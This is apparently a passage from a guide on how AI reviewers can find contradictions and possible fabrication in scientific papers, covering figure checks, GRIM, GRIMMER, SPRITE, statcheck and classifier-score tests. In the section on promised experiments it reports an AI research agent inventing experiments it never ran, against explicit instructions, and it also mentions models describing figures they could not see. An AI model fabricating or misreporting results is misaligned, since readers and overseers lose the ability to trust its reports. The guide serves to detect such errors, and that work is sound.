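| Name of the figure and a question about its consistency | 88.7% | 17.2% |

Naming the figure, without suggesting that anything was wrong with it, raised the rate of diagnosis almost fivefold, so much of the difficulty is deciding which figure to check. But even when the figure was named, models missed the conflict about four times out of five.

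The general instruction made no clear difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR submissions and found that asking models to cross-check the abstract, tables and figures raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Doubling the detection rate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would have meant a rise of 4.3 points, which is within their margin of error for the instruction (from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 9.1). In addition, many of Alharbi's errors were in the text alone. The two models Alharbi tested, both older and with downloadable weights, never reliably checked an error against its figure. Half of the reviews they wrote without access to the figures described figures anyway.

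The obvious remedy is to check a paper's figures one at a time, naming each in a separate prompt, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They had the models choose the three figures most central to the paper's claims and check those together, which gave a diagnosis rate of 4.8%. The flawed figure was among the three in only 34% of runs, so importance is a poor guide to where the mistakes are. Checking every figure would avoid having to choose among them but could produce many false alarms. When the prompt named the flawed figure, four in five reviews raised some concern about it, but the study counted concerns generously, and nobody measured how many concerns the models would raise about a sound figure.

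Showing models the conflicting parts of a paper side by side also seems to help less with figures than it did with the isolated passages from the breast cancer papers. For 14 manuscripts, Zhang and colleagues showed the models the flawed part of the figure beside the clause it contradicts. The models diagnosed 15.5% of the conflicts, compared with 22.6% when they had the whole paper and the figure's name. Fourteen papers are too few to tell these rates apart, but both are far below the 12 of 13 contradictions that GPT-5 found in the breast cancer passages.

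An AI reviewer needs the page images. In 20 of the manuscripts, the evidence of the conflict was only in the drawing, such as the route of an arrow or the height of a bar, and none of the 120 reviews based on the extracted text diagnosed the conflict.

### Sample sizes across sections

The reviewer compares the size of each sample across the abstract, methods, tables and captions. The counts conflict if the paper gives two sizes for the same group at the same stage. A drop from one stage to the next is normal, because participants leave studies and researchers exclude incomplete records. If 120 people start using a sleep app and a table covers 104 of them, the reviewer should check whether the paper explains the missing 16 before objecting.

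A large difference can also be legitimate. Zubeldia and colleagues planted an error in a paper by changing a sample of 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in the body but not in the abstract. Astronomers do sometimes cut a catalogue to a tenth of its size by keeping only the brightest objects, so whether such a difference suggests an error depends on whether the paper describes a selection like this. In the example paper, a caption that mentions 200 test questions would conflict with the 250 in the methods section unless the figure covers only some of them.

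### The method and the results

The reviewer checks whether the method, as described, could have produced the reported results. It compares the data sets, conditions, metrics, measurement times and number of runs. The example paper averages three runs in Table 2, so a later reference to "the best of our five runs" would be a conflict unless it describes another experiment. The statement "The new method needs no labelled data" would conflict with a methods section that describes tuning the method on 500 labelled questions. The authors may have meant that the method needs no labelled data for training, which would make the statement misleading but not false.

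Some of these conflicts undermine the main result. In an example from Alharbi, a paper describes separate data for training and testing, but in the altered sentence the same split is used for both. If that were true, the test scores would be weak evidence of performance on new data.

A paper that reports a result without a corresponding method is incomplete, but it doesn't necessarily contradict itself. If the sleep-app paper reported heart rates but never mentioned a device for measuring them, the authors might have cut the description to save space or invented the heart rates. The reviewer should check the appendix and then ask how the authors obtained the data.

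### Promised and delivered experiments

Introductions and methods sections often announce experiments, and the reviewer should look for a result for each one. A missing result may only mean that the authors moved the experiment to a supplement the reviewer didn't receive, or that the conversion software lost a table. The paper contradicts itself if, for example, it cites Table 5 for the result and Table 5 is about something else.

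AI reviewers should also trace reported findings back to the experiments behind them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) examines papers by an AI system that extends existing research, and found several that described additional experiments the system had never run. The writing agent did this despite explicit instructions not to include nonexistent results. The invented experiments tended to appear not in the main results but in ablations and analyses, where human reviewers might easily miss them.

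The developers could recognise these fabrications because they knew which experiments the system had run. A reviewer with only the manuscript may see just a sentence such as "We observed similar gains with larger models", with no number, table or description of the models. Human authors also write such sentences about real experiments, so the sentence justifies asking for the data but isn't enough to suggest fabrication.

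### The conclusions and the results

Each conclusion should have a supporting result. The clearest conflict is a reversed direction, as when a paper concludes that accuracy falls with model size but its tables show a rise. A conclusion can also exaggerate. If the example paper concluded that its method "outperforms the baseline in every setting", it would be generalising from a single test set, though the numbers may all be real. A conclusion may also refer to only some of the experiments, so the reviewer should read the surrounding sentences before objecting.

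Alharbi's results suggest that models find an error much more easily when it is visible in a single sentence. Without figures or the instruction to cross-check, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of the numbers that contradicted another part of the paper. Neither model found any of the reversed trends.

*ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers from a study of faulty research logic, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system detected 27% of the errors. It often overlooked numerical inconsistencies, and it sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. If the reviewer records the outcome of every comparison, a program can prevent such omissions by checking that each unresolved conflict appears in the final review.

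### How sciwrite-lint divides the work

Samsonau's sciwrite-lint runs many of these comparisons as separate checks. Thirteen of its 23 checks use a language model to compare parts of the manuscript:

| Comparison | Checks | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract with body | 1 | Factual claims in the abstract that the body contradicts |
| Prose with tables | 1 | Numbers in the text that differ from the table |
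| Sections with one another | 1 | Numbers, claims or framing that change between sections |
| Figures with captions, text and tables | 4 | Wrong captions, descriptions, axis labels or plotted data |
| Sample sizes | 1 | Sizes that differ between sections without explanation |
| Promises with results | 1 | Contributions that the paper announces but does not deliver |
| Interpretation with evidence | 2 | Misread statistics, and causal claims the study design cannot support |
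| Totals and percentages | 2 | Sums that do not add up |

No check specifically compares one table with another. The check that compares sections might miss the difference between 71.8 and 70.4 in the example paper if both tables are in the results section.

A vision model first describes every figure in words. A text model then receives the paper and these descriptions and answers a separate question for each check. This keeps the system small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, but the text model doesn't receive the figures themselves. If the description of a diagram leaves out an arrow, the text model can't detect that the arrow contradicts the caption.

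Samsonau reports that sciwrite-lint found 67 of 68 planted errors. All of these were fake citations or broken cross-references, which code can find without a language model. In a separate test, the larger of two vision models caught all 62 planted figure errors and the smaller one caught 85%. Samsonau has not yet evaluated at scale the checks that compare the figure descriptions with the text.

The published precision figures are also of little use for estimating the coverage or precision of the tool's thirteen comparison checks. Claude Sonnet judged 379 of the tool's findings and rated 14% correct, 60% wrong and 26% uncertain. At least 1,592 of the 1,755 findings in that evaluation concerned references, and Samsonau has since replaced the method for matching references.

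## Recomputing the reported numbers

Some contradictions appear only after a calculation, because the numbers look compatible until someone adds, multiplies or divides them.

In October 2024, Megan Liu and two colleagues published a paper in the journal *Chemosphere* on flame retardants in household items made of black plastic. They estimated that kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms of one retardant per day. For comparison they took a US safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, and gave the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms. The exposure seemed to come close to the limit, and news outlets advised readers to throw out their black spatulas. But the multiplication was wrong:

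7,000 × 60 = 420,000

The estimated exposure was about 8% of the limit, not 83%. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, found the mistake by redoing the arithmetic, and the journal published a correction that December. This looks like an honest error, since the paper gave both numbers needed to expose it. Redoing the multiplication would not have revealed an error in the limit of 7,000 or the estimate of 34,700.

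### Totals and percentages

Parts have to add up to their total. Suppose the example paper describes its 250 test questions as 96 in biology, 88 in chemistry and 76 in physics. These add up to 260, which conflicts with the 250 unless ten questions count towards two subjects. The total would be right if there were 66 physics questions.

A percentage has to match a whole number of items:

percentage = 100 × count / total

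The 96 biology questions are 38.4% of 250. One more question would make it 38.8%, so a biology share of 38.5% is impossible.

Rounded percentages may not add up to 100. For example, three equal groups are each reported as 33%, which adds up to 99%. With *k* categories, rounding can shift the sum by up to *k* times half a unit of the last printed digit. For three whole percentages the limit is 1.5 points, so rounding cannot explain a sum of 97%. The check also requires that each item belongs to exactly one category and that all the percentages have the same denominator. If people could tick several answers, the sum can legitimately exceed 100%.

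An overall average has to follow from the averages of its parts, weighted by their size. If the new method scored 74% in biology, 70% in chemistry and 66% in physics, its overall accuracy would be:

(96 × 74 + 88 × 70 + 66 × 66) / 250 = 70.5%

The unweighted average is 70.0%. Neither average matches the 71.8% in Table 2, so the reviewer would have found a contradiction between numbers that look reasonable together.

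### Means of whole numbers

GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", is a test by Nick Brown and James Heathers for averages of whole numbers. Whole numbers add up to a whole number, so only certain averages are possible. Crone and Green give the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. That mean is impossible, because ratings that add up to 174 give a mean of 174/25 = 6.96, and the next possible total, 175, gives 7.00.

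In general, take a mean *M* from *N* people, and let *h* be half a unit of the last printed digit, which is 0.005 for two decimals. The mean is possible if there is a whole number *S* such that:

(*M* − *h*) × *N* ≤ *S* < (*M* + *h*) × *N*

For the mood ratings, *S* would have to lie between 174.375 and 174.625, where there is no whole number.

GRIM catches fewer wrong means as samples grow. A sample of 25 people can produce only 25 of the 100 two-decimal means from 6.00 to 6.99, so a wrong mean typed at random would pass about a quarter of the time. With 80 people it would pass about 80% of the time, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean passes. Every one-decimal mean passes with 10 or more people. An AI reviewer should record such cases as "not testable", because "passed" would suggest that the test could have failed.

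Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply GRIM to 71. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine. All nine articles contained at least one reporting error. This is good evidence that the test works when experts choose where to apply it, although authors who share their data may not be typical.

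Applied carelessly, GRIM produces false accusations. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five conditions:

- The original data are whole numbers. Ages often break this rule, because researchers may calculate them from dates of birth.
- The mean is a direct average of those numbers, with no weighting or conversion to another scale.
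- *N* is the number of people behind this particular mean, which may be smaller than the full sample.
- The number of decimals is clear. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not, so a dropped zero changes the result.
- The authors rounded in the usual way.

The second condition was at issue in a dispute over experiments on whether men respond to the smell of sexually aroused women. A critic, John Sakaluk, found several apparently impossible means. The original researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, so the correct denominator was two or three times the number of participants. With that denominator, some of the means became possible. Similarly, in the mood example, if each of the 25 people answered two questions and the paper averaged all 50 answers, the mean could be 349/50, which is exactly 6.98.

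Rounding matters most when a mean only just fails. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, each group had 40 people and the reported means included 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest possible means are 227/40 = 5.675 and 231/40 = 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* classes both as borderline failures. Both means would be possible if the trial's authors had cut off the third decimal instead of rounding. The journal later retracted the trial article over wider concerns about its data and p-values.

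### Standard deviations and whole data sets

GRIMMER extends GRIM to the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely values spread around their mean. Jordan Anaya, who devised the test, found by simulation that only certain SDs can occur with a given mean and sample size. A later version by Aurélien Allard needs only a short calculation. *GRIMMER*, a guide on CRAN, the public archive for the statistics language R, describes a program for it.

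The calculation uses the sum of the squared values, *Q*, which also has to be a whole number:

*Q* = (*N* − 1) × SD² + *S*² / *N*

*Q* must also be even if *S* is even and odd if *S* is odd, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even.

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 5.04 and an SD of 1.19 for 25 people answering on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7. The mean passes GRIM, since answers that sum to 126 give 126/25 = 5.04. Before rounding, the SD could be anything from 1.185 to 1.195, which puts the sum of the squared answers between 668.7 and 669.3. That sum must be a whole number, so it can only be 669. But it must also be even, because the sum of the answers is even, so the SD is impossible. The nearest possible SDs are 1.17 and 1.21.

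GRIMMER needs the same conditions as GRIM, and its formula also assumes that the authors divided by *N* − 1 to calculate the SD. Most statistical software does this, but some programs divide by *N*, so a reviewer should try both before reporting a contradiction. In this example, the SD of 1.19 fails either way. Larger samples weaken this test too. With an SD of about 1.2 reported to two decimals, the range for *Q* always contains a suitable whole number in samples of about 85 or more people.

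SPRITE reconstructs data sets that could have produced the reported statistics. It needs the mean, the SD, the sample size and usually the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose 10 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 4.00 and an SD of 3.16:

1. The program starts with any set of answers that has the right mean, such as ten 4s. The SD is 0.
2. It raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged. With one 5, one 3 and eight 4s, the SD is 0.47.
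3. It repeats this until the SD matches the reported one.

Here the search can find only one set of answers, five 1s and five 7s. That might be plausible for a question about a divisive politician, but for a question about how well people slept, it would be odd that nobody chose a middle answer, and the reviewer should ask to see the data.

Most means and SDs fit many data sets, so a reviewer should run SPRITE repeatedly to see what those data sets have in common. SPRITE searches by trial and error, as Crone and Green point out, so its failure to find a data set doesn't prove that none exists. Judging whether a reconstructed data set is realistic also takes knowledge of the subject, which makes SPRITE less conclusive than GRIM.

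In the best-known use of these tests, critics applied GRIM, GRIMMER and other checks to four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab and found at least 150 inconsistencies and impossible values. Applying SPRITE to another of the lab's studies suggested that some children aged three to five must have eaten at least 46 carrots. Crone and Green report that journals retracted 15 of the lab's papers. Yet when critics later examined the raw data behind the lab's articles about a pizza buffet, they found that many of the impossible means came from misstated sample sizes and wrong calculations.

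### P-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. Psychology papers usually report the p-value with the test statistic, which measures how strongly the data depart from "no effect", and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size or the number of groups. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from these two numbers.

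The program statcheck does this recalculation automatically. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe its four steps:

1. Convert the article to plain text.
2. Find statistical results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association.
3. Recalculate each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
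4. Compare the two p-values, and mark the difference as "gross" if it changes whether the result is significant.

One of their examples is "*F*(2, 56) = 1.203, *p* < .001". The recalculated p-value is about .31, so the result isn't significant. The likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, because an *F* of 12.03 would give a p-value below .001.

The comparison has to allow for rounding of the inputs. A paper might report "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05", although a *t* of exactly 2.0 gives *p* = .055. The unrounded *t* could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. The reported result is possible, so statcheck accepts it.

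Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight major psychology journals. It found readable results in 16,695 of them, 258,105 p-values in all:

| | Any inconsistency | Gross inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of articles with readable results | 49.6% | 12.9% |

Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Deliberate rounding could cause this difference, but so could authors checking welcome results less carefully or journals preferring significant results.

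Some of the p-values that statcheck flagged were correct. In a sample of 49 articles, an earlier team had checked by hand and found 4.3% of p-values inconsistent, whereas statcheck flagged 7.2% of those it could read. Part of the difference arose because statcheck doesn't account for p-values adjusted for multiple testing, and part because it counts "*p* = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero. The headline estimate that about half of all articles contain an inconsistency is still credible, since the manual check found at least one in 53% of its articles.

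The program also read only 67.5% of the results in that sample, mainly because it skips tables and results with an extra number in the middle. In a later test on more than 1,000 hand-checked results, its developers reported an accuracy of over 95%. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt reanalysed the data and estimated precision at about 60% and coverage at about 52%. These figures can all be right because only about 5% of the results were wrong, so a program that approved every result would have been about 95% accurate.

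When a reported p-value doesn't match the recalculated one, the reviewer should check whether an obvious mistake explains the mismatch before reporting it. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles, after excluding an article in which all 15 tests had failed. One of those 15 was "χ²(120) = 9.8, *p* = .002", but the recalculated p-value is 1. With one degree of freedom instead of 120, a χ² of 9.8 does give .002, so perhaps the authors put the number of participants where the degrees of freedom belong.

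### Accuracy moves in steps

The reasoning behind GRIM also works for machine-learning papers. If a system's answers are either right or wrong, its average accuracy has to be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions times the number of runs. In the example paper, 250 questions and three seeds make 750 answers, so accuracy moves in steps of 1/750, or about 0.13 percentage points. The nearest possible values to the new method's 71.8% are:

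538 / 750 = 71.73%, which rounds to 71.7%

539 / 750 = 71.87%, which rounds to 71.9%

With ordinary rounding, 71.8% is impossible. It would be possible with five seeds, since 897/1,250 = 71.76%. The reviewer can test other numbers of runs in the same way and include the baseline's 62.5%:

| Runs | Baseline, 62.5% | New method, 71.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | impossible | possible (359/500) |
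| 3 | possible (469/750) | impossible |
| 4 | possible (625/1,000) | possible (718/1,000) |
| 5 | possible (781/1,250) | possible (897/1,250) |

So the authors may have run both systems four or five times and described this wrongly, or they may have lost one of the new method's three runs. They may also have truncated 71.87% to 71.8% instead of rounding it. The ablation's 70.4% doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it is possible with any number of runs (176/250).

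This test doesn't apply if answers can earn partial credit, or if the paper averages accuracy across subjects without weighting them by size. The authors may also have dropped a few faulty questions, which would change the denominator. The test is fairly weak here because 750 of every 1,000 one-decimal percentages are possible, so a random wrong number would pass three times out of four. With 1,000 or more answers, every one-decimal accuracy passes. Many machine-learning test sets are larger than that, so authors who report a second decimal make their results much easier to check.

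### Scores that depend on one another

Papers about classifiers, which sort items into categories, often report several scores calculated from the same few counts. Precision is the share of items the classifier puts in a category that actually belong there. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the category's items that the classifier finds. Specificity is the share of items outside the category that it leaves out.

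The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

If a paper reports a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60 for one category, F1 has to be (2 × 0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 + 0.60), or about 0.69. Because both inputs may be rounded, the reported F1 could be 0.68 or 0.69. An F1 of 0.75 would contradict the other two scores.

This check fails for macro-averages, which are unweighted averages over several categories. Suppose the authors of the example paper built a filter for new test questions and tried it on 100 usable and 50 faulty ones. It labels 50 of the usable questions correctly and calls everything else faulty:

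| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 50/50 = 1.00 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Faulty | 50/100 = 0.50 | 50/50 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Macro-average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Putting the averaged precision and recall into the F1 formula gives 0.75, but the average of the two F1 scores is 0.67. A reviewer who expected 0.75 would report a contradiction in a correct table. Some authors calculate macro-F1 from the averaged precision and recall, so either value can be legitimate.

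The same problem arises when researchers split their data into several parts, called folds, and average the scores over them. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, give an example with five folds. Pooling the counts gives a precision of 0.7465, a recall of 0.7390 and an F1 of 0.7427, which matches the formula. Averaging the five scores gives a precision of 0.7606, a recall of 0.7391 and an F1 of 0.744, but the formula would give an F1 of 0.750 for that precision and recall. When researchers don't report how they averaged, Fazekas and Kovács recommend testing both methods and reporting a contradiction only if the scores fail both tests.

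Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present *mlscorecheck*, a program whose general test searches for any set of counts that could have produced all the reported scores. In their example, with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, a classifier that gets 81 positives and 850 negatives right has an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.4894. If the reported accuracy were 0.8474 instead, no combination of counts would fit all three scores.

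Such a test can sometimes reveal what went wrong in an experiment. Several papers had reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the womb. Their data set covered 38 premature births and 262 others. One paper gave a sensitivity of 91.39%, a specificity of 97.33% and an accuracy of 94.47%. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of cases, so it should have been about:

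(38 × 91.39 + 262 × 97.33) / 300 = 96.6%

The authors had mentioned that they created artificial examples to raise the number of premature births to 244. With that number, the calculation matches the paper:

(244 × 91.39 + 262 × 97.33) / 506 = 94.5%

Averaging over folds could explain the difference, so Fazekas and Kovács tested all 918 ways to distribute the original 300 cases over five folds. None could produce the reported scores. The classifier was probably tested partly on artificial examples that closely resembled its training data, which makes a classifier look better than it is. An earlier team had reached the same conclusion by rebuilding the methods of 11 such papers, which took far more work. The scores in these papers may well be real outputs of flawed experiments rather than fabrications.

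Fazekas and Kovács describe the contradictions they find as certain, which is true of the arithmetic, but a contradiction may also mean that the tester made a wrong assumption about the experiment. The scores in one highly cited paper on skin lesions seemed impossible until Fazekas and Kovács noticed that the paper used an unusual weighted definition of sensitivity and specificity. For scores averaged over folds, the program's classification tests cover accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, but not F1.

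### Leaving the arithmetic to code

An AI reviewer should use the language model to find the inputs and ordinary code to do the calculations, as Skepthical does. Current models can multiply 7,000 by 60, but code gives the same answer every time, an editor can rerun it, and it can try hundreds of fold arrangements without skipping one. Separating the two jobs also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a finding is wrong, either the model extracted the wrong input or someone chose the wrong test, and the record shows both the input and the test.

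A language model is useful here because papers report their results in many ways. A program like statcheck searches for fixed text patterns, while a language model can read a table, connect it to a footnote and recognise that "three random seeds" refers to the same experiment. For the new method's accuracy, the claim list already contains the value, the number of questions and the number of runs. The code also needs the number of printed decimals, whether each answer is scored simply as right or wrong, and whether the paper averaged over all answers.

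If a paper doesn't state the number of runs, the code can try every reasonable number and report which ones fit. The program by Kovács and Fazekas has separate functions for different kinds of experiment, so users have to think about which kind the paper describes.

Before reporting a failed test, the reviewer should reread every input on the page image, as for any other contradiction. It should then state the result and its assumptions. For the example paper, the finding could read: "With 250 questions, three runs and ordinary rounding, no whole number of correct answers gives 71.8%. The figure is possible with five runs, or with three if 71.87% was truncated to one decimal. How many runs does Table 2 average, and how did you round?"

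## Deciding what a contradiction means

By this stage the reviewer has a list of possible contradictions, and even a sound paper usually produces a few. Some will be the reviewer's misreadings, and others will have an innocent explanation that the paper leaves out.

### Confirming a finding

Before reporting the example paper's mismatch between 71.8% in Table 2 and 70.4% in Table 3, the reviewer should take six steps:

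1. Quote both passages word for word, with their locations. Here that means the two table rows, both captions and the sentence about three seeds in the methods section.
2. Reread the passages on the original page, in case the conversion software changed them.
3. Try innocent explanations, such as rounding, a different subset of the data or a table left over from an old draft. Work out what else would be true if each explanation were right.
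4. Recompute the numbers under every explanation that remains.
5. Grade the severity by asking what would change if the less favourable number were the correct one.
6. Ask the authors a question that they can answer with data.

Steps 3 and 4 take the most thought. Suppose the ablation used only one of the three runs. A run with 176 correct answers scores exactly 70.4%. If the other two runs had 181 and 182 correct answers, the average would be 71.87%, which the authors might have truncated to 71.8%. Gaps of five or six questions between seeds wouldn't be surprising.

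An outdated table could also explain the contradiction. Suppose the authors reran the main experiment with five seeds just before the deadline and updated only Table 2. Table 3 would still contain the old 70.4%, and the methods section would still list three seeds. This would also explain how the paper could report 71.8%, which is impossible with three runs. The reviewer shouldn't pick a favourite explanation, because one that fits may still be wrong, and an imaginative reviewer can explain away almost anything.

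An accuracy of 70.4% would reduce the improvement from 9.3 points to 7.9, and the improvement reported in the abstract from 14.9% to 12.6%, but the new method would still beat the baseline. The discrepancy matters more for the ablation. If removing one component lowers accuracy by one point, the unexplained gap of 1.4 points is larger than that component's effect.

"How many of the 250 questions did the method answer correctly in each run behind Tables 2 and 3?" is a better question than "Can you explain the discrepancy?", which authors can answer with a story. Counts of 176, 181 and 182 would resolve the discrepancy, and the reviewer could check them. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) recommends asking for the raw data for a similar reason. Authors may need a long time to rerun an analysis or agree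 on an explanation, but they can release a data file immediately.

### Errors in honest papers

Errors are so common in published papers that finding one is almost no evidence of fabrication. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 machine-learning papers from two conferences and a journal. GPT-5 first listed possible mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that disagrees with a table, then rechecked each one and removed apparent false alarms. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. At NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

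Most of these mistakes were not contradictions between results. About 54% were in mathematics and formulas, and 9% were in tables and figures. In a typical contradiction, a robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Both the checker and the human who verified the finding rated it minor.

To validate the checker, team members examined all 316 of its findings in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The papers weren't typical, since the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each. GPT-5's precision on PaperAudit-Bench was far lower, but the scoring there was stricter. Many of the checker's false alarms came from unusual notation or text-recognition errors. In one case, the text-recognition software dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 flagged the resulting formula.

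The team also inserted 90 errors into copies of its own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the average paper contains more mistakes than the checker reported:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5

This is only a rough estimate, because inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

The rise in mistakes per paper at NeurIPS doesn't show that researchers have become less honest. Longer papers have more room for mistakes, and NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file only in 2024. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the check on the first ten pages of each paper. The average still rose, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation. Hurried writing before deadlines may also contribute.

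Mathematics is a useful comparison because pure mathematicians usually have no data to fabricate. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples to statements in 656 preprints from before August 2026. About 30% had a minor error with a simple repair, and 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim. Among 137 preprints from August and September, the shares were 16% and 1.5%. Many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop.

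Estimates of how often honest papers contain errors depend on the checker, because a better checker will find more mistakes in the same papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the best model's coverage of errors in policy research rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, so these estimates will go out of date quickly.

### How much a contradiction raises the probability

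How much a contradiction changes the probability of fabrication depends on how often that kind of contradiction occurs in fabricated papers and in honest ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of papers are fabricated, or 200 in every 10,000. A common kind of contradiction appears in 60% of fabricated papers and 30% of honest ones. A rarer kind appears in 30% of fabricated papers and 1% of honest ones.

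| What the reviewer finds | Fabricated papers (of 200) | Honest papers (of 9,800) | Probability of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction of the common kind | 120 | 2,940 | 120 / 3,060 = 3.9% |
| A contradiction of the rare kind | 60 | 98 | 60 / 158 = 38% |
| No contradiction of the common kind | 80 | 6,860 | 80 / 6,940 = 1.2% |

The common contradiction is twice as frequent in fabricated papers as in honest ones, but it raises the probability of fabrication only from 2% to about 4%. The rare one raises it to 38%, which is a serious concern, though the paper is still more likely to be honest than fabricated. A clean result lowers the probability only to 1.2%.

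The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × (rate in fabricated papers / rate in honest papers)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 2 for the common kind of contradiction and 30 for the rare kind. Odds of 1 to 49 (2%) become 2 to 49 after the common kind and 30 to 49 after the rare kind.

A ratio of about 2 is realistic for contradictions in general. Cole and colleagues compared 50 retracted reports of clinical trials with 50 unretracted ones from the same journals. Three scientists who didn't know which reports had been retracted searched all 100 for statements that could not both be true. A contradiction counted only if they and a senior colleague all agreed on it. They found at least one in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others, a ratio of 1.75. They found three or more in 70% and 34%, a ratio of 2.1.

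However, a retracted paper isn't necessarily fabricated. Journals had retracted only 23 of the 50 reports for misconduct, and four of those 23 contained no contradictions.

The starting figure of 2% is even less certain. *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) cites a similar figure from a survey in which 1.97% of researchers admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. That is a share of researchers, not of papers, and some people presumably don't admit it. For clinical trials, *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* cites an estimate that 25% may be "flawed or fraudulent", a category that includes honest failures. If 25% of papers in a field were fabricated, the common contradiction would raise the probability of fabrication to 40% and the rare one to 91%.

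Reviewers need a separate estimate of how common fabrication is in papers by AI agents. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. Not every defect is a fabricated result, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' work suggests that misattributed numbers are more common than fabricated ones in such papers.

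A contradiction is also weaker evidence if the reviewer sometimes misreads papers. Suppose the reviewer wrongly reports the rare kind of contradiction in another 1% of honest papers. It then flags 196 honest papers instead of 98, and the probability that a flagged paper is fabricated falls from 38% to 23%. Rereading the page before reporting a contradiction removes some of these errors, which makes the remaining findings stronger evidence of fabrication.

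### Which contradictions are most telling

Contradictions that honest authors rarely produce are the strongest evidence of fabrication. Anyone can make a typing error, round a number or leave a table out of date. P-values that don't match their test statistics are also common, and statcheck flagged them in about half of the psychology articles it could check. The impossible 71.8% could also be an honest mistake, because a wrongly stated number of runs would explain it.

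A contradiction is harder to explain if it remains under every reasonable reading and would take several separate mistakes to produce. Suppose the sleep-app paper reports questionnaire answers from week eight, but its dates show the study lasted five weeks. If the text, a table and a figure all describe the week-eight answers in detail, a single typo in the results can't be the cause. The reviewer should still check whether one of the dates is wrong.

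Evidence on particular types is thin. Cole and colleagues found three types significantly more often in retracted reports:

- pairs of factual statements that couldn't both be true
- errors in arithmetic, such as subgroups of five, five and six patients that supposedly made 15
- groups that the authors described as similar although the published numbers differed significantly.

In an example of the last type, a heart study described two groups as comparable at the start, although their average ejection fractions (a measure of how well the heart pumps) were 29.4 and 36.1. With about 200 patients in each group, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials.

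None of the 50 unretracted reports contained an error of this last type, but that is weak evidence that it is the rare kind in the calculation. A type that occurs in 5% of honest papers could easily be missing from a sample of 50, and most of the retracted reports didn't contain one either. Cole and colleagues say they don't know whether any type points to fabrication in particular, so a reviewer who calls a contradiction "typical of fabricated data" is guessing.

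### Several contradictions with one cause

When a paper contains several contradictions, a reviewer can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the contradictions are independent, meaning that the first doesn't make the second more likely, either among honest papers or among fabricated ones. If they are independent, two of the rare kind turn odds of 1 to 49 into 900 to 49, a 95% probability of fabrication.

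Contradictions in a paper often aren't independent. If the example paper's authors updated Table 2 and forgot the rest, that one oversight produced both the mismatch with Table 3 and the impossible 71.8%. A single wrong sample size can make a dozen means fail the GRIM test. The reviewer can check whether correcting one number would remove several contradictions and, if so, count them as one.

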